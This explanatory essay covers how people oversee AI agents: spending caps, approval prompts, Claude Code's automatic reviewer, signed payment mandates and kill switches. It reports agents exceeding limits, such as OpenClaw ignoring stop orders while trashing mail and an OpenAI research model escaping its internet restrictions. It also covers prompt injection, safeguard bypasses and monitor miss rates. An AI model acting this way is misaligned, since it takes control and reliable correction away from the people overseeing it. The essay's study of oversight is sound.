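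OpenAI expects users to eventually "delegate purchases entirely to their agent", according to Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026). Users would set limits by amount, category or period and approve all purchases within them in advance. Business Today writes that users can already set spending limits, but OpenAI's statement describes this as a future feature. Some other wallets already offer such limits. For example, MoonPay's PayBox lets users restrict an agent to purchases under $100 (Fortune, 2026).

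Wagman (2026), the founder of an AI company, argues in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* that requiring people to approve every purchase will not last and shouldn't, because an agent that needs approval is only a faster checkout button. This undersells the agent, which would still do the searching and comparing, and those take much longer than approving a purchase with a fingerprint. The argument is stronger for small, frequent purchases. Someone whose agent buys her groceries, bus tickets and printer ink would get several prompts a day and might soon approve them without reading.

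### Muse and Sentinel

Meta's agent, Muse, uses a form of tiered authority. According to Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026), the user must approve every purchase. For other tasks, she can let Muse act without asking and choose how long that permission lasts. For example, she might let it read her email indefinitely and write to her son's school for a month, but make it ask before it writes to anyone else.

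A separate program, Sentinel, enforces these permissions. Meta built it to sit between Muse and the internet. When Muse proposes an action, Sentinel allows it, blocks it or refers it to the user, as Axios explains. Sheasha (2026) writes in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that Meta's engineers assumed the agent might be under attack. Muse runs in a sealed-off part of a computer in Meta's cloud, where it can't see real passwords or override Sentinel. If a prompt injection makes Muse try to send the user's tax return to a stranger, Sentinel can still block the message or ask the user about it.

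Payments are probably easier for Sentinel to check than information, because comparing a payment with an approval is simple, while deciding whether a document is confidential takes judgment. Test versions of Muse uploaded confidential information without permission, and in at least one case Muse got around the safeguards and exposed personal photos, according to the Reuters reporting in etailment's *Meta Muse* (2026). Meta may have fixed these faults since, but it offers up to $130,000 to anyone who demonstrates a successful prompt injection against a single user, so it evidently doesn't consider the problem solved.

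Because Sentinel belongs to Meta, it can protect a user from Muse's mistakes but not from Meta's decisions. If Meta made Muse favour shops that pay Meta, the company would have no reason to make Sentinel intervene.

### Why a limit is different from an instruction

In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel gives the example of a shopper who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. The shopper may have given the agent access to her shop account weeks earlier, so the agent can present a valid access token, a piece of data that the shop accepts as proof of permission. Her instruction not to buy stayed with the company behind the agent, so the shop has nothing to check the order against and completes it.

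A spending limit given as an instruction is text that the model reads along with everything else. The model can misread it, lose track of it during a long task, or follow a contrary instruction on a web page. If a model ignores the instruction once in every 1,000 purchases and makes twenty purchases a month, there is about a 21% chance that it will ignore it at least once in a year. Nothing then limits how much it spends. A card network that enforces a limit declines any payment above it, whatever the model has read or misunderstood.

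The card network, though, can check only details such as the amount, the seller and the date. It can't enforce "nothing I'd have to iron", so the shopper still has to rely on instructions to the agent for most of what she cares about.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a set of technical rules for purchases by agents, lets other companies see more of a user's instructions by recording what the user asked for and approved in signed mandates. The signature is a number computed from the mandate's text and a secret key. Anyone can check it with the matching public key, and the check fails if even one character of the mandate has changed. If a mandate allows one pair of running shoes for up to $120, an agent can't secretly raise the limit to $180, and a seller or payment company that checks the mandate can refuse a $150 order.

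Wagman points out that a signature can prove what the user authorised but not that the agent understood her preferences or acted in her interest. The signed text could also misstate her request. Luitel therefore suggests that the agent's company turn her request into limits that other systems can enforce, and show her those limits before the agent starts. For the shirt, the limits would let the agent search for fifteen minutes but not buy anything or pass buying power to another agent. Most people could check that list, but the list for a house move would be much longer.

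### The swimsuit and the bank balances

An incident in a Wall Street Journal story carried by Mint shows what approval checks can miss. Annica Benning returned a swimsuit and asked her agent, from a startup called Instinct, for alternatives from the same site. The agent picked one and sent her a link to approve the purchase. Benning says she never approved it, but she received an email confirming the purchase and couldn't cancel the order. By her account, the agent needs approval for credit card purchases, but it had paid for this one with store credit.

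A wallet's check covers only payments that go through the wallet. An agent can still buy things with gift cards, loyalty points or cards that a shop has on file. A user can remove her saved cards from shop accounts, but she has to remember where they are. It would be safer for the agent's maker to require approval before the agent places an order, whatever the payment method.

Benning's agent also booked a dinner for an evening when she had other plans, at a restaurant that charged $50 a head for no-shows. A spending limit would not have stopped the booking, because the agent paid nothing at the time. The agent later persuaded the restaurant to waive the fee.

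In the other incident, Shane Mac, who runs a startup, had two Grok Bot agents from SpaceXAI. One, called Personal CFO, could read his bank accounts but not move money, and the other worked with his company's Slack, a team messaging service. Mac thought his personal and work setups were separate, but Personal CFO confused two chat groups with similar names and posted a picture of his checking and savings balances to a work channel. Personal CFO in effect had a spending limit of zero, and it still harmed him. A limit on where it could send messages would have prevented this.

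### A holiday for under $3,000

Suppose a woman tells her agent to book a week in Lisbon for two in June, for under $3,000. PYMNTS, a site that covers the payments business, uses a similar example to argue that someone who sets a budget hasn't approved every choice the agent makes inside it. The agent might spend the money like this:

| Item | Cost | What the agent chose |
|---|---|---|
| Two return flights | $1,180 | The airline, the dates and a nonrefundable fare |
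| Seven hotel nights | $1,260 | The hotel, its district and its cancellation terms |
| Bags and seats | $160 | Two checked bags and seats together |
| Travel insurance | $140 | Whether to buy it, and which policy |
| Airport transfers | $90 | A private car instead of the metro |
| Total | $2,830 | How much of the budget to use |

She may have been just as happy with a $2,100 trip. The budget can also push the agent towards a worse choice. If refundable flights cost $220 more, the total would be $3,050, which is $50 over budget, so the agent would have to pick the nonrefundable fare or save money elsewhere. She might have gladly paid the extra $50 if the agent had asked.

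An agent can make serious mistakes without exceeding its budget. Wagman imagines one that books a $5,000 family holiday with nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel forty minutes from the beach. It also accepts an offer from the airline's own agent that quietly removes the checked bags. The user authorised every payment, and every company delivered what the agent ordered.

Now suppose that the woman has general caps on her agent's wallet. Each cap stops something different.

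| Cap | What it stops | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| $500 per purchase | One payment of $1,180 for the flights | The same flights as four single tickets at $295 each |
| $1,500 per merchant per month | A dishonest shop that keeps charging her | The same loss spread over several shops |
| $3,000 per month | Any total above $3,000 in a month, however the agent splits it | A $2,830 trip in late May and another in early June |

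The agent could buy the whole holiday without exceeding the per-purchase cap. It could buy the flights as four tickets, pay for the hotel in three instalments of $420, and buy the bags, insurance and transfers separately, making ten payments of no more than $500 each. It might do this without trying to evade the cap, because splitting a payment is an obvious way to complete a purchase after a shop declines the full amount.

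Only the monthly cap firmly limits the total. If the agent makes 40 payments to ten merchants in a month, it could lose up to $20,000 under the per-purchase cap alone and up to $15,000 under the per-merchant cap alone, but no more than $3,000 under the monthly cap. The other two caps are still useful because they slow losses and give her time to notice.

Caps also block purchases she wants. If the agent books the flights and hotel through one travel site, the $2,440 payment exceeds the per-merchant cap. Once the holiday is paid for, the monthly cap leaves only $170 for groceries and everything else. A cap on each task would suit her better. She could come close to that by following Kiplinger's suggestion of a separate bank account with a limited balance and moving $3,000 into it for the trip. As long as the account has no overdraft, split payments can't total more than $3,000.

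### Who pays when the agent gets it wrong

Aaron Painter, who runs the security company Nametag, told Kiplinger that users currently tend to pay for their agents' incorrect purchases because banks treat whatever an agent buys as authorised. According to Kiplinger, American Express is the only card provider that currently covers incorrect purchases by AI. Target treats an agent's choices as the customer's own, according to PYMNTS.

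The wallets' protections mainly cover problems other than an agent buying the wrong thing. ChatGPT Wallet preserves a card's usual protections, such as those against defective goods. Muse pays through Link, a wallet from the payments company Stripe, and Link's protections include lost or damaged items and fee-free returns on eligible purchases, according to The Paypers' *Meta launches Muse AI agent with Stripe link checkout*. Free returns would help someone whose agent bought an unwanted kettle, but probably not someone whose agent booked nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend.

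Wagman suggests deciding in advance who bears a loss, for example whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. When card companies introduced chips, they made whichever party hadn't adopted them bear certain losses from counterfeit cards, which gave everyone a strong reason to upgrade. By Wagman's test, Instinct should pay for the bikini, because it could have extended its approval step to store credit, while its customers had no easy way to discover the gap. If the woman going to Lisbon named a weekend and the agent booked another, the agent's company should pay. If she said only "in June", the answer is less clear, although the agent could have asked her.

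A company that had to pay for every mistake might make its agent ask about everything, and some users would blame the agent for purchases they simply regretted. But the company can spread the cost across all purchases. If one purchase in 200 goes wrong and the average loss is $60, refunding every loss costs 30 cents per purchase. The company can also make the agent more accurate, which a user can't. I think these are good reasons for the company to bear the loss when the agent clearly departed from its instructions.

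Someone has to be able to show what those instructions were. PYMNTS describes one tool for this, the Legal Context Protocol, which keeps a record of the merchant's terms and of what the agent accepted. It also holds back expensive or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them. For the Lisbon trip, a record could list the destination, month and budget as the woman's choices, and the nonrefundable fare and private car as the agent's. This would help in a dispute and show her what to specify next time.

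US Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced in July 2026, takes up part of this idea. It would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records of their actions. Luitel objects that the bill doesn't expressly require records that connect the agent's company, the shop and the payment service, each of which can verify only what it sees. A shared record would also be harder to falsify. If the company that might have to pay for a mistake keeps the only copy, it has a reason to understate the mistake.

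Even a complete record may not show why the agent chose a particular hotel. OpenAI takes no cut of purchases for now, according to *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Wallet lets its AI agents shop without seeing your card* (Constantin, 2026). If OpenAI started taking a cut, Wagman would want enforceable rules on whose interests the agent serves and how it discloses paid influence.

### Caps on a much more capable agent

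Spending caps still work well when the agent is far more capable than the principal, because setting one only requires her to know how much she can afford to lose. Even an agent that understands travel, tax and contract law better than anyone alive can't spend more than its account holds.

But a cap limits only the money that leaves the account, and a capable agent can do more and more without spending any. Mac lost privacy, and Benning nearly owed a no-show fee. An agent with permission to sign contracts could commit money that it can't yet spend. A phone plan at $60 a month for two years uses $60 of this month's cap but binds her to pay $1,440. She can limit the length or total cost of the contracts the agent may sign on its own, as some American states limit gifts made under a power of attorney.

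The harder problem is that a user will have better reasons to raise her agent's spending cap as the agent improves. Suppose her agent spends $500 a month and saves her 2% on whatever it buys. Raising the cap to $3,000 would save her up to another $50 a month. If a better agent saves 15%, the same change is worth up to $375 a month. If the agent spent the full amount, she would come out ahead on average as long as the chance of losing the extra $2,500 in a given month stayed below 15%, and a better agent would probably also lose money less often. The agent could make this case to her persuasively, and it might be right.

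A user can still keep a cap on money she can't do without, such as next month's rent, because an average gain wouldn't make up for losing her home. For everything else, people will probably raise their caps, and those who don't will pay somewhat more for the same things. When speed matters, competition puts less pressure on people to drop caps than to drop approvals. If concert tickets sell out in two minutes, an agent with a $200 cap can buy one while its user is asleep, but an agent that needs her fingerprint can't.

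There is little sign of this pressure yet. Dellinger's *ChatGPT Is Ready to Reach Into Your Wallet* reports that agents booked only four rides and placed 500 food orders with Uber in the last week of October, out of about 320 million rides and deliveries. The count may miss agents that Uber didn't recognise. Stripe reports that agent purchases through Link grew 38-fold in a month, but Exame's *Compras feitas por agentes de IA crescem 38 vezes em um mês* (2026) notes that Stripe gave no absolute numbers, so the growth may have started from almost nothing. Dellinger also cites an American Bankers Association survey in which 77% of people were concerned about letting an AI agent make payments.

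Companies are moving faster than their customers towards letting agents spend without approval for each purchase. Stripe lists budgets that work this way as a future feature of Link, and OpenAI has a similar plan. If one popular agent drops the fingerprint scan and people like it, rivals will find it hard to keep theirs.

### Shops that refuse agents

Other businesses also limit what an agent can buy, and the principal has no say in these limits. According to Steele, Amazon moved to block Muse almost as soon as it launched, and in November United Airlines announced restrictions on agents that also cover access through travel agencies. Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Delta bars purchases by agents. Schwab and JPMorgan block agents, and the restaurant booking service Resy has said it will delete the accounts of people who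 use them.

Some of these blocks may protect customers. If a bank keeps all agents out, an agent that obeys a malicious email can't log in and empty someone's savings. Others may mainly protect the business. Inquisitr cites a TechCrunch report that Amazon wants shoppers to use its own agent, Alexa, which would leave them relying on the seller for advice about what to buy.

The woman going to Lisbon can raise her spending cap in a minute, but she can't lift United's restrictions on agents. If United has the best flight, her agent may book a worse one, and she won't know unless it tells her which airlines it couldn't use. She should ask it for a list of them and check their flights herself. OpenAI has published a guide for businesses on allowing agents to use their sites, but until more businesses do, an agent's "cheapest flight" may be only the cheapest among the airlines that accept its bookings.

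## Permission prompts in Claude Code

ChatGPT Wallet asks for a fingerprint before each purchase, which for most people will mean a few times a week. Programmers who work with AI agents have had to answer approval prompts dozens or hundreds of times a day, so their experience is the best evidence so far of how constant prompts affect people's judgment. Much of that evidence concerns Claude Code, the AI company Anthropic's agent for writing and running software.

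### From asking to automatic review

Claude Code originally asked its user before it changed any file or ran any command, such as one that starts a program or deletes a folder. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) calls this default "purposefully conservative". Anthropic admits that users couldn't give the agent a large task and walk away, because it would soon stop and wait for approval.

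Many users bypassed the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off.

Auto mode replaces most of the prompts with a second AI model that reviews the agent's actions. Anthropic released it as a trial in March 2026 and made it the default for new sessions on most paid plans from 14 August, although users who had set a different default kept it. In October it announced that most Claude apps would start to do the same, which extends automatic review to people who never write code.

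Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the review works:

1. Reading files, searching and editing files inside the project go ahead without review, because they either change nothing or are easy to check and undo.
2. Riskier actions, such as running a command or fetching a web page, go to the second model. It makes a quick check and leans towards blocking.
3. If the quick check flags an action, the model reasons about it at more length and makes a final decision.
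4. If it blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks the user.

The second model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, because these might persuade it to approve something harmful. It treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user approves it. In one example, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared computer system, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode would block this because the job might belong to someone else.

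### What a 97% approval rate means

Users accepted 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's March article, and 97% according to its August one. Anthropic suspects that many people were approving by reflex, a problem it calls approval fatigue. But a high approval rate may only mean that the requests were fine. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 30 of them are bad. A user who refuses exactly those 30 and a user who refuses 30 at random both approve 97%, but the second lets about 29 of the bad ones through.

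To tell these users apart, a test has to include a request known to be bad. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the evaluation measured. Partway through each session, a request to run a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary prompt. The command would not run even if the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

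Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the full comparison.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. Requiring their approval on top of automatic review would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

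Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is a likely reason, but testers who clicked quickly would also have reached their fiftieth prompt sooner, so part of the decline may come from careless testers making up more of the later group.

Anthropic designed this test of its own product, and the testers had no work of their own to lose. People protecting their own files would probably look harder. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful.

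### When people do better

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides an independent check with a task closer to what personal agents do. In the study, 113 Americans who didn't work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the task required, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

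In Yan's study, participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones. Anthropic's testers caught only 17% even early in their sessions, so fatigue can't explain most of the gap between the two studies. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the money or data involved. Staying alert is also easier when seven of 18 requests are questionable than when only one in a whole session is.

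For a second group, a model let eight harmless actions through and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven excessive ones. These participants blocked 53.9% of the excessive actions, so the filtering reduced the number of prompts but didn't make people more careful. Anthropic's reviewer avoids this weakness because it normally blocks a dangerous action itself and tells the agent to find another way.

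A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, much as Muse's users can. They chose "ask" rather than "allow" or "never" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the agent asked them about an excessive action, they approved it two-thirds of the time. Overall they blocked only about 40% of excessive actions. Yan added some participants to this group later without random assignment, so the comparison is less reliable than the others. Some of the approvals may also reflect what people wanted. Nearly everyone in all three groups was happy for the agent to call the airport and confirm the flight, which counted as excessive because nobody had asked for it.

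Professional programmers aren't necessarily more careful. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference small enough to be chance. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review. This may be because heavy users hear about more problems, but the pattern remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents.

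A code edit is easier to review than a command because the user can read what has changed, whereas a command may be a single line that starts a long program they can't see. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents handle people's files, found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it analysed. In 80 of those, users had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt told them too little about what they were approving.

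### What automatic review misses

Auto mode makes mistakes too, and it did worse on actions from real work than on the testers' commands. When Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, auto mode missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. It also blocked 0.4% of a sample of 10,000 ordinary actions.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the second model detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who tells the agent to tidy up a set of changes hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite their history. Anthropic's engineers warned in March that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems, and called it "arguably a regression" for anyone who already checked every action carefully.

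Anthropic's August article gives some evidence from real use. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the sessions.

Anthropic had another company, Trajectory Labs, test auto mode with 720 prompt injection attempts, and none succeeded. Willison (2026), a software developer who had predicted a coding agent security disaster, wanted more independent confirmation before believing that Anthropic had solved the problem.

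### Why people might review plans better

Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts work. Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. One explanation is that people are better at reviewing a few large choices they understand than many small ones they don't.

Suppose a woman asks a personal agent to organise her move to another city, which takes 200 small actions. If she has ten minutes for reviewing, she can give each action three seconds, or each item in a ten-item plan a minute. When she reads "sell the sofa" in the plan, she remembers that she promised the sofa to her brother. She needs no expertise to notice the conflict, but she could easily miss it at the 140th prompt, particularly if that prompt was only a request for permission to post to a website.

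The difference between 39% and 3% doesn't prove that people read plans more carefully. A plan contains many choices, and a user may reject it because of any one of them. If she objected to 3% of individual choices, she would reject a plan with sixteen independent choices about 39% of the time, even if she reviewed each choice no more carefully than a prompt. Rejecting a plan may also just be a convenient way to ask for a revision.

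A better test would put a known flaw in a plan and count how many people found it, as Anthropic did with prompts. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) came fairly close. It had 248 people work with an agent on six everyday tasks, including booking flights and paying a credit card bill, and varied whether they took part in planning, execution or both. Taking part helped people correct imperfect plans and execution mistakes, but it also tired them, and in some tasks it made the plan worse. It didn't help them judge when to trust the agent, possibly because a wrong plan could look plausible. As agents improve, their wrong plans will probably look even more plausible.

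A person who reads a plan also relies on the agent's account of what it will do, which Anthropic hides from its automatic reviewer. She can judge whether the plan suits her but not whether the agent will follow it, so the two kinds of review could support each other. For example, she could approve a plan to give her sofa to her brother, and the automatic reviewer would block any attempt to sell it. Most of auto mode's misses involved doubtful consent, so a specific plan should give it better evidence of what she agreed to.

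A single approval at the start may not be enough for a long task, because circumstances change. Devin, another coding agent, has a checkpoint for the plan and one for the finished code, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) mentions an experiment in which 48 participants preferred checkpoints during a task to a single one at the end.

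Salerno and colleagues also recommend that tools distinguish between refusing one action and refusing a whole approach. If the woman stops her agent from phoning a removal company at nine in the evening, she may want it to call in the morning, or she may have decided to hire a van and move everything herself. The agent can't tell which from a plain "no." They warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may have been tired or short of time.

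### How experienced users supervise

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) looked at how people's supervision of Claude Code changed as they used it more, at a time when it still asked for permission by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with about 5% for new users.

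Anthropic interprets this as experienced users no longer checking every step and instead watching for trouble. This is plausible, since someone who approves each action in advance rarely needs to interrupt. However, the most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic adds that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input. People who reach 750 sessions are also presumably those who liked the agent, so the change may partly reflect who kept using it.

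The agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. These questions are more like plans than permission prompts, because the agent is asking the user what she wants.

Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, and should focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene when it matters. The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the prompt data support the part about approving every action. It is less clear whether people can monitor agents in other fields. Anthropic acknowledges that software is unusually easy to check, because a developer can run it and see whether it works. A user can't test a letter to a landlord that way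 before sending it.

### Whether the user is still in charge

Automatic review can protect people from accidents without leaving them in charge. Auto mode mainly checks for actions that destroy something, can't be undone or reach outside the user's own systems. An agent could build a website around a design the user hates without doing anything auto mode is meant to stop. Anthropic also wrote the default rules and trained both the agent's model and the reviewer's, so a user who doubts the agent has some reason to doubt the reviewer too.

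*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, though not Claude Code. It found that these products often make people choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer that they can't inspect or control much. Claude Code does somewhat better, since users can read its default rules, add actions to block and list the systems they trust. Programmers who take the trouble to do this get real control, but most users of a personal agent probably won't edit a list of rules.

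The reply is that users lost little control when the prompts went away. Someone who refuses only 5% of dangerous requests has little real control over what the agent does, even though she formally approves every action, and without prompts she can spend her attention on plans and results. I agree that little control was lost, but whether attention shifts to plans and results depends on what people do with the time they save. Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who gave their agents more autonomy compensated by reviewing actions more closely or adding safeguards.

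*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for Anthropic about satisfied customers, also suggests that people use much of the time they save to run more agents. Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, usually has three or four sessions open at once and checks on them when he needs to. He once started an agent at 10 pm and had three sets of code changes to review in the morning.

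But some of these customers keep some decisions for themselves. Zhou switches auto mode off when the agent reviews a colleague's code, and he reads each review before it goes out. Evan Magnussen, an engineering manager at Garner Health, doesn't let auto mode approve emails or Slack messages, because he dislikes having the agent speak to other people for him. At the software company Gusto, Chad Kunsman checks each action by hand when he works on systems that customers depend on. Because each of them reserves only a few decisions, he may actually read the prompts he gets.

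A large capability gap would weaken all these kinds of review, though probably not equally. Prompts about individual commands would fail first, because the user would understand even fewer of them. She could still judge whether a plan matched her wishes, as long as the agent described it honestly. Automatic review can work even when the reviewer is less capable than the agent, because recognising that an action deletes something is easier than doing the whole task. In March, Anthropic used Sonnet 4.6 to review the actions of agents that could run on the stronger Opus 4.6. But a much stronger agent might find a way to cause harm through steps that each look harmless.

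### The 25% figure

Anthropic reports that among business customers that had adopted auto mode, people who used it submitted about 25% more pull requests (proposed sets of code changes). Auto mode may well have caused some of this difference, since an agent that isn't waiting for approval can do more work. But the keenest developers were probably among the first to switch it on, and they may already have been submitting more. Anthropic could test this by giving auto mode to a random half of new accounts and comparing the two halves.

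More pull requests also don't always mean better software. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers had noticed code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain. But managers can count pull requests far more easily than they can measure how well a team understands its own code. A company that believes the 25% figure will be reluctant to go back to permission prompts, whether or not auto mode caused the difference.

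## Stopping an agent: the OpenClaw inbox incident

Developers who let Claude Code run without permission prompts rely on being able to interrupt it. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs work at Meta on making AI systems do what people intend, found that she couldn't interrupt her own agent. She was running OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can connect to email and other accounts, on a Mac mini and sending it instructions from her phone.

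### Four messages in four minutes

After the agent had done well for weeks on what Yue called a toy inbox, she gave it her real one. In posts that Willison reproduces, she says she told it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to." The real inbox was too big for the agent's context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. When the window fills up, OpenClaw compresses the earlier text, a step called compaction. According to Yue, her instruction disappeared during this step.

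The agent began to trash Yue's mail in bulk. One command covered everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of messages to keep, and its commands later included a note to keep looping until all the old mail was gone. Her screenshots show that she asked at 6:00 pm what it was doing, told it at 6:01 not to do that, and ordered it to stop at 6:02 and again at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands until she ran to the Mac mini and killed every process on it.

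News reports differ on the damage. The Indian Express' *When AI agents misfire* says in one passage that the agent deleted all her emails and in another that it trashed and archived hundreds. In her messages, Yue said only that it was deleting her emails. The figure of hundreds comes from the agent's reply when she asked about it afterwards, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. Archived mail stays in the account, and Gmail normally keeps trashed mail for 30 days, so she may have lost few emails permanently.

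Yue called it a rookie mistake and said that the agent's weeks of success with the toy inbox had made her overconfident. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI alignment director* notes that she worded her orders to stop differently each time. None of them worked. A user shouldn't have to search for the right words in an emergency.

The agent also said it had saved a new rule in its memory file requiring it to show the plan and get approval before acting. A rule in a file is less likely to vanish than one in a long conversation, but the model still has to read and follow it. Limiting the agent's access would have been safer. Yue had asked only for suggestions, which the agent could have made with read-only access to the mail. It then couldn't have trashed anything, even if it forgot its instructions.

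### What a stop has to reach

Yue could end the incident because the agent was running on one machine she could reach. An agent that has worked for someone for months may leave more behind when it stops.

| What may carry on | What could still happen | How to end it |
|---|---|---|
| The running program | It goes on deleting mail | Kill it from outside, without relying on a chat message |
| Scheduled tasks | The agent starts again on Monday morning | Delete the schedule |
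| Stored passwords and access tokens | Any program that finds them can open the accounts | Cancel them with each account provider |
| Tasks handed to other agents | A second agent keeps negotiating with removal companies | Cancel each task, or make its permission end with the first agent's |
| Outsiders who trust the agent | A landlord accepts an offer it made yesterday | Tell them |

Closing an app may not even deal with the first two. Willison noted in February that Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, skipped scheduled tasks while its app was closed and ran them automatically once the user reopened it. A user who closed the app to stop a bad task could have restarted the task by reopening the app to see what had gone wrong. Anthropic may have changed this since.

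Products can also limit permissions so that the user has less to revoke. ChatGPT Wallet's substitute card numbers work only once, so an agent that has gone wrong can't reuse one, and a month-long permission in Muse expires automatically. Expiry dates are especially useful for tasks the user has forgotten about, but they don't help in the first few minutes, when an agent can do a lot of damage.

Some actions also can't be undone. Yue's agent moved messages within her own account, but Engadget's *Claude can help manage your email inbox* reports that users can now allow Claude to send email without their approval. Stopping an agent doesn't bring back an email that someone has already read.

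### Telling the people who dealt with the agent

People who appoint human agents have also had the problem in the last row of the table. According to the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, a principal can generally withdraw an agent's authority at any time, even if she promised not to, though she may owe compensation for breaking the promise. The main exception is authority that secures a debt or protects another of the agent's interests, such as a lender's power to sell property that a borrower has pledged.

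Withdrawing an agent's authority doesn't automatically affect outsiders. If a seller reasonably believes that the agent still has authority, the principal may have to honour the deal. In the English case of *Summers v Solomon* (1857), the manager of a jewellery shop regularly ordered stock from a supplier, and the shop's owner paid. After leaving the job, the manager ordered more jewellery in the owner's name and disappeared with it. The owner had to pay because he had never told the supplier that the manager no longer worked for him.

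Cheong and colleagues doubt that AI systems count as agents in law, so a court might treat an AI agent's orders differently. But a shop that has filled those orders for months has the same reason to expect payment as the jewellery supplier did. The person who stops the agent therefore needs to know whom it has dealt with. Her sent mail and bank statements are better sources than the agent, as long as it couldn't alter them. She may be stopping it because she no longer trusts what it tells her.

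Signed mandates could do some of this work for her. The signature proves that she authorized the agent, not that she still wants to, so a shop would also need to check whether she had withdrawn the mandate. Shops already do something similar with card payments: they ask the card network for approval, and the network declines if the customer has cancelled the card. If shops checked mandates this way, she could cancel hers in one place. Until they do, she has to contact each shop.

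### OpenAI's 35 seconds

OpenAI had trouble stopping one of its models in September. A research model in training found a gap in the restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. An automatic monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff weren't sure whether it was supposed to. Someone stopped it manually about two and a half hours later.

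On 9 November OpenAI announced a central system for stopping such runs. OpenAI's *Control Room* states that the system halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) explains that each research job gets an identification number, and whenever the job requests output, the software that runs the model checks whether that number still has permission. If someone has stopped the job, the software refuses the request. Stopping output can take up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores recent permissions to cope with the volume of requests.

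Stopping a job doesn't depend on the job's own code. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that OpenAI put the check where the model runs because researchers write their own job code and change it often. If Control Room breaks down, the software refuses every request. Yue's chat messages had neither advantage, since they could work only if OpenClaw processed them properly.

However, Control Room leaves the stopped job's own code running, so anything the model has already started can continue. Suppose Yue's agent had launched a program that trashed five emails a second. The program could trash 175 emails in the 35 seconds before the model stopped, then keep going without it. To stop the program, Yue would have to kill it or cancel its access to her mail.

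Control Room also covers only OpenAI's research. Raj reports that OpenAI has separate tools for taking down models it serves to customers. The useful equivalent for one person would be a button in her account with the model's provider that blocked all further requests from her agent. She could press it from her phone, and it would work even against a very capable agent, unless the agent had another model to run on.

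The 35 seconds start only when someone decides to stop the job. In September, most of the delay came between the alarm and that decision. Yue decided within about a minute because she happened to be looking at her phone, and she might not have been looking at it at three in the morning.

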